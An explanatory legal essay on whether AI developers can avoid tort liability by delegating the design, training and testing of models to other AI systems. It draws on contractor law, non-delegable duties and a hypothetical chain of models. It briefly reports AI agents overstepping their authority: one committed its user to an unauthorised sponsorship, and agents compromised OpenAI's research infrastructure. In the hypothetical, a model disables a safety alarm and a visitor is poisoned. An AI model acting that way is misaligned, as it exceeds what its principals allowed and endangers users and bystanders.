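# Why AI developers cannot delegate safety duties to the systems they build

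## Legal duties, delegation and AI systems that build AI systems

AI companies now use their existing models to write code for new ones, run experiments, monitor training and review the results. If a system built this way injures someone, the developer (the company that trains a model or directs its training) may argue that a machine did the work. Whether that argument can defeat a claim for compensation is mainly a question of tort law.

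A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation. In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Canada, judges made most tort law by deciding cases, and legislatures can change it by statute. Each American state has its own version, so courts in different states can reach different answers on the same facts. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty does not depend on a contract or an AI statute. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore expects the common law of torts to be the main way frontier AI development is governed until legislatures regulate it properly.

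How the old rules apply to these companies is much less settled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues knew of little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. Two years later, Ramakrishnan pointed to a first major batch of lawsuits, over harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly induced.

### One wet floor and four kinds of liability

Suppose a cleaner washes a shop's floor every morning. One day the cleaner uses too much soap, leaves the floor slick and puts out no sign. A customer slips and breaks a wrist.

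Most accident claims are claims in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take due care. The customer must prove four things. First, the cleaner owed a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others. People who clean floors for the public to walk on owe this duty. Second, the cleaner breached the duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done. Courts give weight to the customs of the trade, so if every other cleaner in town puts out a yellow sign, the missing sign counts heavily against the cleaner. Third, the breach caused the injury. If the customer fainted and would have fallen on a dry floor too, the soap did not cause the fall. Courts also usually refuse compensation for injuries that nobody could have foreseen. Fourth, the customer suffered damage, so there is no claim if nobody falls.

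The cleaner is therefore liable, but cleaners rarely have much money, so the customer would rather sue the shop. The shop may itself have been negligent, for example by hiring a cleaner known to flood floors or by refusing to buy signs. If the managers did nothing wrong, the shop's liability depends on who the cleaner works for.

When an employee's carelessness on the job harms a customer, the shop is vicariously liable. This means it is liable for a wrong that someone else committed, even if the shop was not at fault. If the customer proves that the employee was negligent in the course of the work, the shop pays.

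If the cleaner instead works for an outside firm, that firm is an independent contractor, hired to produce a result (a clean floor) and in control of how it does the work. The shop is ordinarily not liable for a contractor's carelessness, so the customer must seek compensation from the firm, though this rule has many exceptions.

A non-delegable duty changes that outcome. If a court holds that the shop's duty to keep its floor safe for customers is non-delegable, the shop pays for the outside firm's carelessness as though its own managers had been careless. The name misleads people, because the shop can still delegate the cleaning but remains liable for how it is done. The customer still has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care.

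Strict liability removes even that requirement. The customer would win even if the shop's cleaner had dried every tile and put a sign in every aisle. Courts do not apply strict liability to wet floors but reserve it for a few kinds of case. One is abnormally dangerous activities, for which van der Merwe and colleagues give the examples of "keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas".

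### Handing over a task, control or liability

"Delegation" can mean handing over a task, control or liability. Handing over a task means letting someone or something else do the work. Handing over control means also letting the delegate choose how to do it. Handing over liability means no longer having to pay when the work goes badly. A shop that hires an outside cleaning firm hands over the mopping and most decisions about soap and schedules, but the law determines whether it also hands over liability.

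AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using software tools) make it easy to hand over control along with the task. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a case from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the search and let the agent decide how to carry it out, but he had never authorised a payment of that size. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

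Developers can also delegate a task while keeping control of the important decisions. Anthropic has described its model Claude diagnosing and repairing a broken data pipeline, testing the fix, and then asking an engineer whether to deploy it.

The legal dispute is about who pays for harm, since tort law does not generally stop a developer from giving tasks to software or letting the software decide how to do them. The comparison with the cleaning firm is weaker here. A customer who cannot recover damages from the shop can at least sue the firm, but no one can collect damages from an AI delegate (an AI system to which a developer gives the design, training, testing or deployment of another system), because it owns nothing. If delegation relieved the developer of liability, the deployer (the person or company that puts the model to use) would be liable if it had done something wrong. Otherwise,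 the injured person would bear the loss.

### How much of the work AI systems do

Delegation to AI has gone furthest in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. By November, Anthropic put the share of new code above 90%, according to Linford's *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (2026). Google's figure is 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers review the code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. These shares measure the volume of code, not how much of the thinking has shifted to AI, and Anthropic gives the same caution about its own line counts.

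The best figures on research more broadly come from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record the same month, though the company's supply of computing power had grown too. A second OpenAI study, in November, estimated how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46%, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays the caveat that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to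 delegate.

Success rates for individual tasks vary widely around the averages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A 79% success rate is high enough to tempt a busy team to stop checking, even though the agent did not complete the task alone in about a fifth of cases.

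AI systems are also doing more of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. This is a real gain, since human engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. Claude also writes most of the code now, so the reviewer is mostly checking work by its own family of models.

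AI systems have begun to do safety research too. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

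The total effect is harder to estimate. Anthropic has tried to measure the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, but Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the index. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses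 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this themselves.

AI agents can carry out a great deal of research that someone else has framed, but they are still weak at producing a new method from scratch. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had devised and the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gains, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This weakness may not last, so it is a poor basis for a legal argument.

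OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI systems to do more of the work of AI development. OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It adds that such a researcher could also work on safety and alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend). Anthropic wrote in June 2026 of "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems" and thinks that a system able to design its own successor could come before most institutions are ready for it. According to Linford, Anthropic warned investors in its amended share prospectus that AI-driven acceleration of research might imminently cross a threshold in the company's own safety policy.

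For now, people make the final decisions, according to the companies. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company paused some of its training in July 2026 after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

### Models A, T and B

An example one step ahead of current practice illustrates the legal problem. A developer gives an AI system, Model A, a goal and a budget of computing power. Model A designs a new system, Model B, chooses its training data, and writes and runs the training code. Another AI system, Model T, then tests Model B and approves it. The developer releases Model B based on that approval, and no employee studies the training or the tests in detail.

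A property company, the deployer, uses Model B to cut the heating costs of an apartment block. Model B switches off a ventilation alarm because the alarm keeps interrupting the boiler. A visitor to the building, the bystander, suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. The visitor has no account with the developer, has not agreed to any terms of service and may never have heard of Model B.

It later turns out that Model A's training rewarded Model B for finishing jobs without interruption, and that none of Model T's tests involved an alarm. Had two engineers made those choices, the bystander's lawyer would call both of them careless and sue their employer. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a released model hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money, and they think it plausible that the developer would be liable for failing to guard against such behaviour.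 But they had no need to ask who built and tested the model. With Models A and T in the picture, the developer has several things to say in its defence:

- "We chose our tools carefully." The developer shows that Models A and T had better records than the engineers they replaced, that staff had checked samples of their earlier work, and that no competitor did more. It is arguing that it committed no breach.
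- "The AI acted on its own." Nobody at the company told Model B to silence an alarm, and nobody predicted that it would. This is the autonomy defence, and it goes to causation and foreseeability. Its appeal comes from a feature of agents that Yao describes, which is that the path to the harm may be one that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee.
- "Someone else changed it or misused it." The property company may have retrained Model B on its own data, or connected it to an alarm system that the developer's instructions put off limits, or a tenant may have tricked it. Lawyers call a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm a superseding cause. Misuse by a third party now tends to count as one, van der Merwe and colleagues write, if the defendant could not have foreseen it.

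## When a person who hires a contractor answers for the contractor's carelessness

A developer that says it chose its tools carefully is raising a defence that courts know from disputes about contractors. Suppose a landowner hires a builder with good references, the builder damages the house next door, and the landowner tells the neighbour to sue the builder. American courts start from the position that the landowner is right. Under § 409 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who hires an independent contractor is not liable for physical harm that the contractor causes, unless an exception in the following sections applies. The Restatement is a summary of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it but do not have to.

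An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness, but a person who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's. Judges have given several reasons for the difference. Kennard (1993), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Privette v. Superior Court*, first notes that the hirer has no right to dictate how the contractor does the work. She adds that the contractor runs its own business, so it can buy insurance, pay for precautions and include the cost of both in its price. Posner (1986), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago in *Anderson v. Marathon Petroleum Company*, reasons that an employer buys people's time and supervises how they spend it, while a hirer buys a finished result and inspects that. He adds that people tend to hire contractors for jobs they know little about, so they are badly placed to notice when a contractor is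 working dangerously.

A hirer is generally not liable for a contractor's carelessness, but courts have made so many exceptions that the rule matters mainly "as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions", a line Kennard repeats from earlier judges. Some exceptions make the hirer liable for its own fault, so the injured person must prove that it chose, instructed or supervised the contractor badly. Others make the hirer liable for the contractor's fault, even if the hirer was careful. Careful selection could therefore help a developer defend against the first kind of claim, but not the second.

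### Choosing, instructing and supervising

Under § 411, quoted in full in *Lopez v. C.G.M. Development, Inc* (Mallano, 2002), a hirer must take reasonable care to find "a competent and careful contractor" for work that could physically injure people if done badly. Franklin Privette, the defendant in Kennard's case, was a schoolteacher who owned some rental properties. He did roughly what the law expects of an ordinary person by checking a roofing firm's references, licence and insurance before letting it work on his duplex. The worker who later sued him dropped the claim of negligent hiring. A hirer who chooses carelessly is liable under § 411 only if the harm comes from the shortcoming that made the choice careless. For example, a hirer who carelessly chooses a haulage firm with a record of drunken driving is not liable under § 411 if the firm's sober driver hits someone because a well-maintained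 tyre bursts.

Other sections deal with what the hirer does after choosing the contractor. Section 410 makes a hirer liable for harm caused by the hirer's careless orders. Section 412 applies to someone who must keep land or goods safe, hires a contractor to repair them and does not take reasonable care to check the finished work. Section 415 covers landowners who open their premises to the public and fail to supervise the equipment and methods contractors use there.

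Section 414 covers a hirer who keeps control of part of the work but does not use that control with reasonable care. In *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (Brown 2002), a crane operator building an overpass for the state had been making his crane less stable so that construction vehicles could get past, and one day it tipped over and killed him. The state's safety staff knew about the practice and had the authority to stop it. The California Supreme Court still ruled against his widow, because the state had allowed the practice without contributing to it by its own conduct. That demanding test protects hirers from claims by a contractor's own workers, but a bystander who relies on the wording of § 414 needs to show only that the hirer failed to use its control with reasonable care.

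Sometimes a hirer chooses well and finds out later that the contractor is careless. Donald Anderson worked for Tri-Kote, a firm that Marathon hired to sandblast the insides of its oil storage tanks. The work raised clouds of dust that causes silicosis, a serious lung disease. Until 1980 the only mask Tri-Kote gave him was a "desert hood", which had a wire mesh in front of the nose and mouth and no supply of fresh air. Marathon's supervisors knew he wore the hood and often saw him come out of a tank with dust on his face, but Marathon did nothing. He died of silicosis, as had the two men who did the job before him.

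His widow also lost, because she had no evidence that Marathon had been careless in hiring Tri-Kote, and most courts did not let a contractor's employee sue over the hirer's later failure to act. Posner assumed that an injured third party, unlike a contractor's employee, could recover from a hirer that discovers its contractor's carelessness and neither corrects it nor ends the contract. The court did not need to decide that point, so later courts can treat his assumption as persuasive but are not bound by it.

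### Work that is dangerous without special precautions

The law on inherently dangerous work grew out of disputes between neighbours. In *Bower v Peate* (1876), an English landowner hired a builder to replace his house with one that had deeper foundations, and the digging removed soil that supported the house next door. The builder had promised to support that house and make good any damage, but he underpinned it badly and it was damaged. According to isurv's *Bower v Peate*, a case note for surveyors, the landowner argued that he was not liable because he had engaged a contractor. The court held that someone who orders work that will naturally harm a neighbour unless precautions are taken "cannot relieve himself of his responsibility by employing someone else" to take them. The builder's promise could determine who ultimately paid, but the neighbour still had a claim against the landowner.

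The United States Supreme Court had reasoned in much the same way in *Chicago v. Robbins* (1862), as Kennard points out. A contractor putting up a building for a landowner dug into the adjoining pavement and left the hole uncovered, and a passer-by fell in. The Court held the landowner liable because he had created the danger for his own benefit.

The modern American versions are §§ 416 and 427. Under § 416, a hirer who should recognise that the work carries a "peculiar risk" unless someone takes special precautions is liable if the contractor carelessly fails to take them, even if the contract required them. Section 427 covers dangers inherent in the work, and courts often treat the two together. Kennard defines a peculiar risk as "a special, recognizable danger arising out of the work itself", such as the danger of knocking down a wall beside a busy pavement. Despite the name, the risk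 does not have to be strange or unusually large. The injured person still has to prove that the contractor was careless, which is not necessary for abnormally dangerous activities, but the hirer is liable even if it was careful itself.

Section 426 exempts the hirer from liability for incidental carelessness, which lawyers call "collateral negligence". The hirer is liable if the demolition firm fails to prop up the wall, but probably not if one of its workers drops a hammer on someone's foot. The test in Kennard's opinion is whether the carelessness concerned the general plan of the work or an "operative detail", and she concedes that judges have called the line "shadowy". Privette himself argued that carrying hot tar up a ladder in buckets was a mere detail of roofing, but the court decided the case without ruling on that argument.

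Critics think the category has become too vague. An article from the State Bar of Michigan traces the Michigan rule to a driving club whose contractor burned brush and let the fire spread to neighboring land. It criticizes the rule for becoming "an essentially undefined strict liability principle" in personal injury cases. Posner has a similar worry, since almost any activity is dangerous without proper precautions.

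English courts have made the category much narrower. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin* (1934), a company that had done acoustic work in a cinema hired photographers to photograph the interior. They lit the room by igniting magnesium powder about four feet from a curtain, which caught fire. On legal advice, the company paid the cinema's owner, then sued the photographers to get its money back, so the court had to decide whether the company had been liable to the owner. The trial judge thought it had not, because he considered the work generally "of quite a harmless nature". The Court of Appeal reversed him. It held that flash photography of this kind was dangerous in itself, so the company had to answer for the photographers' carelessness.

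Seventy-five years later, in *Biffa Waste Services Ltd v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese GmbH* (Burnton, 2008), the same court dealt with a fire at a waste recycling plant in Leicester. A Swedish company, OT, had designed the plant's ball mill, a rotating drum containing about 50 tonnes of steel balls. Welders from another firm were modifying the mill when a spark set fire to combustible material inside. None of OT's employees was in the country. A written risk assessment had rated the danger of fire as medium and listed precautions for grinding and cutting, which were to clear away anything flammable, keep extinguishers nearby, and watch the area for an hour after hot work.

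The trial judge held OT liable, partly on the basis of *Honeywill*. The Court of Appeal could not overrule *Honeywill*. vLex's *Honeywill & Stein Ltd v Larkin Brothers (London's Commercial Photographers) Ltd* quotes the court as calling that decision "much-criticised" but binding. The environmental news site edie reports that the court instead confined the rule to activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. Ordinary welding is not one of them, so OT won.

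The English and American rules now differ considerably. American courts ask whether the work needs special precautions, as welding beside combustible waste might well do. English courts ask whether the work would still be dangerous after the contractor had taken every precaution, so the claim against the hirer is weaker when the risk is easier to control.

### Contractors who cannot pay

Kennard explains that American courts adopted the exception partly so that an injured stranger would not have to depend on the contractor's ability to pay. The hirer and the stranger may both be blameless, but the hirer ordered the work and benefits from it. A hirer who pays the stranger can then claim reimbursement (indemnity) from the contractor at fault, so the hirer ultimately bears the loss only if the contractor cannot pay.

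Posner is more interested in preventing accidents. Suppose a job has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, and the contractor has assets of $200,000. The expected damage is $100,000, but the contractor can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $2,000. A $20,000 precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $50,000 but save the contractor only $1,000. The contractor will skip it and offer the hirer a lower price than a careful firm could. A hirer that isn't also liable therefore has a reason to give its most dangerous jobs to the firms least able to pay for accidents.

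Posner made this argument about abnormally dangerous activities, where he also wanted the hirer to consider doing less of the activity or replacing it with a safer one. His example was a nuclear reactor that blows up and irradiates thousands of people. No court, he wrote, would let the reactor company shift all the liability to a careless contractor who lacked the money to compensate the victims. The same reasoning applies to any job that could cause more damage than the contractor's assets would cover, though courts have not necessarily extended the exception that far.

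A contractor's insolvency does not by itself make the hirer liable. In *Biffa*, both the welders' employer and the main contractor on the site were insolvent, but the hirer, OT, still did not have to pay. It was easier for a court to leave the claimants with that loss because they were companies suing over delay, and insurance had covered the cost of rebuilding. But even an injured person has no claim against the hirer if they can show only that the contractor has no money.

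### California's rule for injured workers

The best legal authority for a developer who wants to delegate safety duties comes from California, where hirers can hand over some of those duties and the liability that goes with them. This line of cases began with Privette's. A foreman told Jesus Contreras, a roofer, to carry ten five-gallon buckets of hot tar up a ladder. Contreras fell, and the tar burned him. He was entitled to workers' compensation insurance, which pays injured employees regardless of fault and in return bars them from suing their employer. He also sued Privette, the hirer, arguing that working with hot tar was inherently dangerous.

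The court rejected the claim and overruled its own earlier decisions. Kennard reasoned that workers' compensation already paid Contreras, and that Privette had in effect contributed to the premiums through the price of the roof. Because the scheme also shielded the roofing firm from indemnity claims, Privette, who had done nothing wrong, would have owed more than the firm whose carelessness caused the accident. In *Camargo v. Tjaarda Dairy*, the California Supreme Court later applied the same reasoning to negligent hiring, so a contractor's employees generally cannot sue the hirer for choosing their employer badly either.

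The California Supreme Court's *Seabright Ins. v. US Airways* (2011) extended the rule to duties based on safety regulations. US Airways had hired a firm called Aubry to maintain a luggage conveyor that the airline used at San Francisco airport. The conveyor lacked guards that the regulations required, and its moving parts caught an Aubry employee's arm. The court held that by hiring Aubry, the airline had implicitly delegated any tort duty it owed to Aubry's workers to keep that workplace safe, including responsibility for noticing that the guards were missing. Justice Werdegar agreed that the airline should win, but only because there was no admissible evidence of how the accident happened. She thought the legislature had meant these duties to protect other firms' employees too, and she warned that the majority's rule could erode workplace safety.

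The California Supreme Court reaffirmed the rule in *Sandoval v. Qualcomm* (2021), describing a presumption that a hirer delegates "all responsibility for the safety of the contractor's workers". The exceptions are narrow. *The Privette doctrine and material suppliers* (Stevens, 2024) lists two, one for hirers who retain control over safety and one for concealed dangers that the hirer knew or should have known about.

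The California cases depend on who was injured, so it is hard to argue that a developer can delegate its duty to test a model just because an airline can delegate its duty to provide safety guards. The cases depend largely on the injured person having another source of compensation, even when the contractor has no insurance. In *Lopez*, a worker fell about 30 feet from a roof, and his employer had illegally failed to insure him. His claim against the property owner failed, partly because a state fund pays workers in that position. The California Court of Appeal's *Bell v. Greg Agee Const* (2004) reached the same result where the employer's policy had lapsed eleven days before the accident and the employer had later filed for bankruptcy. The contractor's solvency did not matter there because the compensation system was available as a backup.

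The California Supreme Court's decision in *Tverberg v. Fillner Construction, Inc.* (2010) does not fit this explanation. The injured man was himself a contractor and had no right to workers' compensation, yet he could not sue the hirer. The court reasoned that he had authority over how to do the work and had therefore taken on responsibility for doing it safely.

A bystander has no such authority and usually no compensation scheme to claim from. In *SeaBright* the California court repeated that courts have "severely limited the hirer's ability to delegate responsibility" and escape liability when the victim is a bystander. It also made clear that US Airways could not have delegated the duty it owed to its own employees. The visitor poisoned by carbon monoxide in the Model B example is a stranger to everyone who built the system, and so is in the same position as the neighbour in *Bower v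 Peate*, not the roofer or the conveyor mechanic.

### Choosing and supervising Models A and T

None of these cases involved software, and it is unclear whether a court would treat an AI system as a contractor. But a court could borrow the rules on choosing and supervising contractors when deciding how much care a developer should have taken with Model A, which designed and trained Model B, and Model T, which tested Model B.

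A developer could start with the checks Privette made on his roofer. The nearest thing to a reference is Model A's record on the particular job. Overall averages are a poor guide, since OpenAI's agents did far better on some kinds of task than on others. The developer would want to know how often Model A had designed training that produced unsafe behaviour, and whether anyone had looked for such behaviour. Evidence that Model A works faster than the engineers it replaced, or writes code with fewer bugs, would not show this. Privette also checked his roofer's licence and insurance. Model A has no licence and cannot hold an insurance policy, so the developer would have to run its own tests in place of the licence and buy any insurance itself.

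A developer can check Model T by giving it systems with known faults and counting how many it finds. Anthropic ran a similar trial of its automated reviewer on old code changes, and the tool would have caught only about a third of the bugs. A developer with a result like that could reasonably keep using the tester alongside other checks, but it would struggle to justify releasing a model on the tester's approval alone. A landowner who let the builder's business partner certify the foundations would find it hard to claim to have chosen an inspector carefully. Similarly, the developer should ask whether Models A and T are versions of the same underlying model, since they might then overlook the same problems.

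Supervision concerns the current job, so a good record or a spot check of earlier work is not enough on its own. Reasonable supervision would probably include having a person read Model A's plan for rewarding Model B and the list of situations in which Model T tested Model B. That person might have noticed that the training rewarded finishing without interruption and that no test involved an alarm. The developer would probably also need to give someone the power to stop the work and have a system for making sure warnings reach that person. If employees had already seen Model A produce this kind of reward and let it continue, the developer would be in Marathon's position, except that the victim would be a third party, the kind of claimant Posner assumed could recover damages.

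Posner's defence of the contractor rule also applies poorly to this developer. He excuses hirers from watching the work because they can inspect the result, but this developer delegated the inspection to Model T. The developer also has more control over the work than most hirers do. It can record every command that Model A runs, halt it at any moment and retrain it afterwards, while a landowner can do little more than complain to the builder or end the contract. The developer could fairly reply that nobody can read millions of lines of logs. The law requires only reasonable care, so a court might accept checks on only a sample of the routine work. It should be less willing to accept sampling for the reward design and the final safety tests, where a mistake can affect every copy of the released model.

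If the developer proves it took all this care, it defeats the claim that it chose or supervised its AI delegates badly. The visitor can still argue that releasing Model B was careless for other reasons, such as poor instructions to the property company about alarms. The visitor can also argue that the duty to test was non-delegable, like the duty to keep a car's brakes working in *Maloney v. Rath* and a school's duty of care during swimming lessons in *Woodland v Essex County Council*. If those arguments fail and the court applies § 409 by analogy, the visitor can seek compensation only from the contractor, which is software with no assets.

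*Biffa* suggests that a court might accept that result. But the court in *Bell* expressly left open what happens when a hirer knowingly engages a contractor without workers' compensation insurance, and a developer always knows that its AI delegate has no insurance. The developer's best answer is Kennard's point about indemnity, that it is unfair to make a blameless party pay when it cannot recover the money from whoever was at fault. That point is weaker when the developer built the delegate itself, because it chose to use a system that nobody can sue in place of engineers it would have had to answer for.

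## What a non-delegable duty is and when courts impose one

A non-delegable duty goes further than an ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Whoever owes it must also ensure that anyone who performs it on their behalf takes reasonable care, and is liable for a failure to do so even if that person seemed a good choice at the time. A developer that chose and supervised its AI delegates with care therefore has a good answer to a claim about its own carelessness, but that care is no defence to a claim that it breached a non-delegable duty to the injured person.

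Three judges of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, defined the duty in much this way in February 2026. *Non-delegable duty expanded*, a note on the case by the law firm Lander & Rogers, quotes them as saying that a delegate is a person performing "a function to which the duty relates". A hospital can therefore be liable for a surgeon's carelessness in the operating theatre, but not for the surgeon's careless driving on the way home.

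A few legal duties forbid the holder from having someone else do the work. In the High Court of Australia's *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Montgomery* (2007), Chief Justice Gleeson described tasks that one particular person must do, perhaps because someone has placed trust in that person. Handing over such a task is improper in itself. By contrast, a developer with a non-delegable duty to test its models could let Model T run every test, and would be liable only if the testing fell short of reasonable care and someone suffered harm as a result.

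Lawyers disagree about whether to call this strict liability. Foster (2026), in *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts*, calls it strict because the holder of the duty can be liable without being at fault, but not "absolute", because either the holder or its delegate must have been careless. That makes it less strict than the rule for stored explosives. However, Foster adds that some statutes require a safe result, not just reasonable care, and the holder of such a duty can be liable even if its contractor did nothing wrong.

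### A careful driver and a careless mechanic

Kathleen Maloney was stopped at a light in a left-turn lane when Ramona Rath pulled in behind her. Rath pressed the brake pedal, but the brakes failed and the cars collided. Like most careful drivers, Rath had had her brakes serviced. Peter Evanchik, a mechanic at Pete's Chevron Station, had overhauled them three months earlier. He saw the car again about two weeks before the accident, after another collision, but did no work on the brakes. During the overhaul, a hydraulic hose was installed badly, so it rubbed against the right front wheel until it ruptured. A mechanic looking at the brakes would have noticed the rubbing, but Rath had no reason to know about it and had no warning from the pedal.

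California's Vehicle Code required every car to have brakes in good working order. Breaking that rule raised a presumption that Rath had been negligent, but she could rebut it by showing that she had acted as an ordinarily careful person who wanted to obey the law would have. She rebutted it and won at trial.

Maloney appealed, and in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968) she asked the Supreme Court of California to change the law, either by making drivers strictly liable when their brakes fail or by making their duty to take care of the brakes non-delegable. Chief Justice Traynor refused to impose strict liability. He admitted that it would be simple to apply to Rath, but he worried about later cases. For example, if one driver's brakes fail, and a broken stoplight on the car ahead means that the driver gets no warning in time to use the handbrake, it is unclear who is strictly liable to whom. Negligence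 law already has rules for dividing up responsibility, but strict liability would need its own, and Traynor thought that only the legislature could write them without years of confusion.

Traynor accepted Maloney's other argument, so Evanchik's carelessness was no defence. His reasons were mostly about who ought to bear the cost. Rath was the main person to benefit from the car. She chose the mechanic, could insist on one who could afford to pay for his mistakes, and could demand reimbursement from him. Insurance against brake failure was properly a cost of her driving, and working brakes mattered greatly to the public. The court sent the case back for a trial on damages only, with one justice dissenting. Traynor added that non-delegable duties reduce the need for strict liability, because they make it more likely that someone injured by carelessness will find a defendant who can pay.

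*Clark v. Dziabas*, another brake case from the same year, shows the limits of the rule. A hydraulic line had ruptured at a soldered repair that an expert called "very amateurish", but no evidence showed who had done the soldering or when. The Supreme Court of California (1968) gave the owner a chance to prove that the defect was already there when he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection would not have found it. If both were true, neither he nor his mechanics had been careless, and he had not breached his duty.

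But the owner had to prove this, which is a heavy burden. *Dutcher v. Weber*, a later California decision, reads *Maloney* and *Clark* as increasing the burden on car owners, who must now account for their mechanics' conduct as well as their own. The burden came from the breach of the Vehicle Code and would not apply to every non-delegable duty. But a developer in the same position would have to account for what Models A and T did, which could be very difficult if it had kept poor records.

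### The American list

Traynor relied on §§ 423 and 424 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which belong to a longer list of exceptions to the general rule protecting hirers. The list's heading refers to a "carefully selected" contractor, so careful selection is no defence.

| Section | When the hirer is liable for the contractor's carelessness |
|---|---|
| 416, 427 | The work carries a peculiar risk or inherent danger unless someone takes special precautions |
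| 417, 418 | The work is in a public place, or on a highway that the hirer must maintain |
| 419–421 | The hirer is a landlord and the contractor is doing repairs |
| 422, 422A | The work is on a building or other structure on the hirer's land, or removes support from a neighbour's land |
| 423 | The hirer's activity threatens death or serious injury unless its equipment is carefully made or maintained |
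| 424 | A statute or regulation requires the hirer to provide specified safeguards |
| 425 | The contractor repairs goods that the hirer supplies, or premises that it opens to customers |
| 427A, 427B | The work is abnormally dangerous, or is likely to involve a trespass or nuisance |
| 428 | The hirer can lawfully do the work only under a public franchise |
| 429 | The customer reasonably believes that the hirer or its staff are doing the work |

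The *Restatement (Third)* volume on physical and emotional harm reorganises these exceptions in §§ 57 to 65 and treats them as vicarious liability.

Neither list binds a court. Harris (2024), in *How the Apparent Agency Tort Doctrine Came Apart*, argues that the Restatement's rules are sometimes "simply wrong" about what courts have decided, and uses § 429 as the example. Yet the idea behind § 429 has support in Florida. According to the FJA Journal (2017), a hirer there is liable for a contractor who appears to be its agent. This could matter to a company that sells testing and gives the work to an outside firm, if customers reasonably believe the company's own engineers are doing it. It would not help a bystander who bought no service and had no belief about who provided it.

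### Pupils, patients and parishioners

English courts put more weight on what the defendant owed the claimant before anything went wrong. In the UK Supreme Court case *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. The teacher and the lifeguard worked for an independent contractor, so the education authority was not vicariously liable for them. The lower courts threw out the claim that the authority owed the girl a non-delegable duty.

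The Supreme Court restored it. Lord Sumption put aside the cases about dangerous work and hazards on the highway, many of which he thought drew arbitrary lines. The remaining cases, he said, have five features in common:

1. The claimant is unusually vulnerable, or relies on the defendant for protection from injury, as patients and children do.
2. A relationship that existed before the accident put the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and from it a court can infer that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect them.
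3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the job itself or gives it to employees or outsiders.
4. The defendant has given a third party some function that is an integral part of that duty, along with the custody or control that goes with it.
5. The third party was careless in performing that function, and not merely in something collateral to it.

On the facts alleged, the girl's claim had all five. A trial court still had to decide whether the teacher or the lifeguard had been careless.

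The duty extends only to what the school undertook to do. If teachers take a class to the zoo, the school is not liable for a careless zookeeper. Sumption also approved an earlier decision in favour of a hospital that had sent a tissue sample to an outside laboratory. The hospital was not treating the person concerned, so that person was not in its care.

Lady Hale, who agreed with him, imagined three girls, each hurt in a careless swimming lesson. Amelia's private school has a contract to look after her. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers, so it is vicariously liable for them. Clara's school hires outsiders, so without a non-delegable duty, she alone would have no claim against her school. Hale doubted that an ordinary person would see the sense in that.

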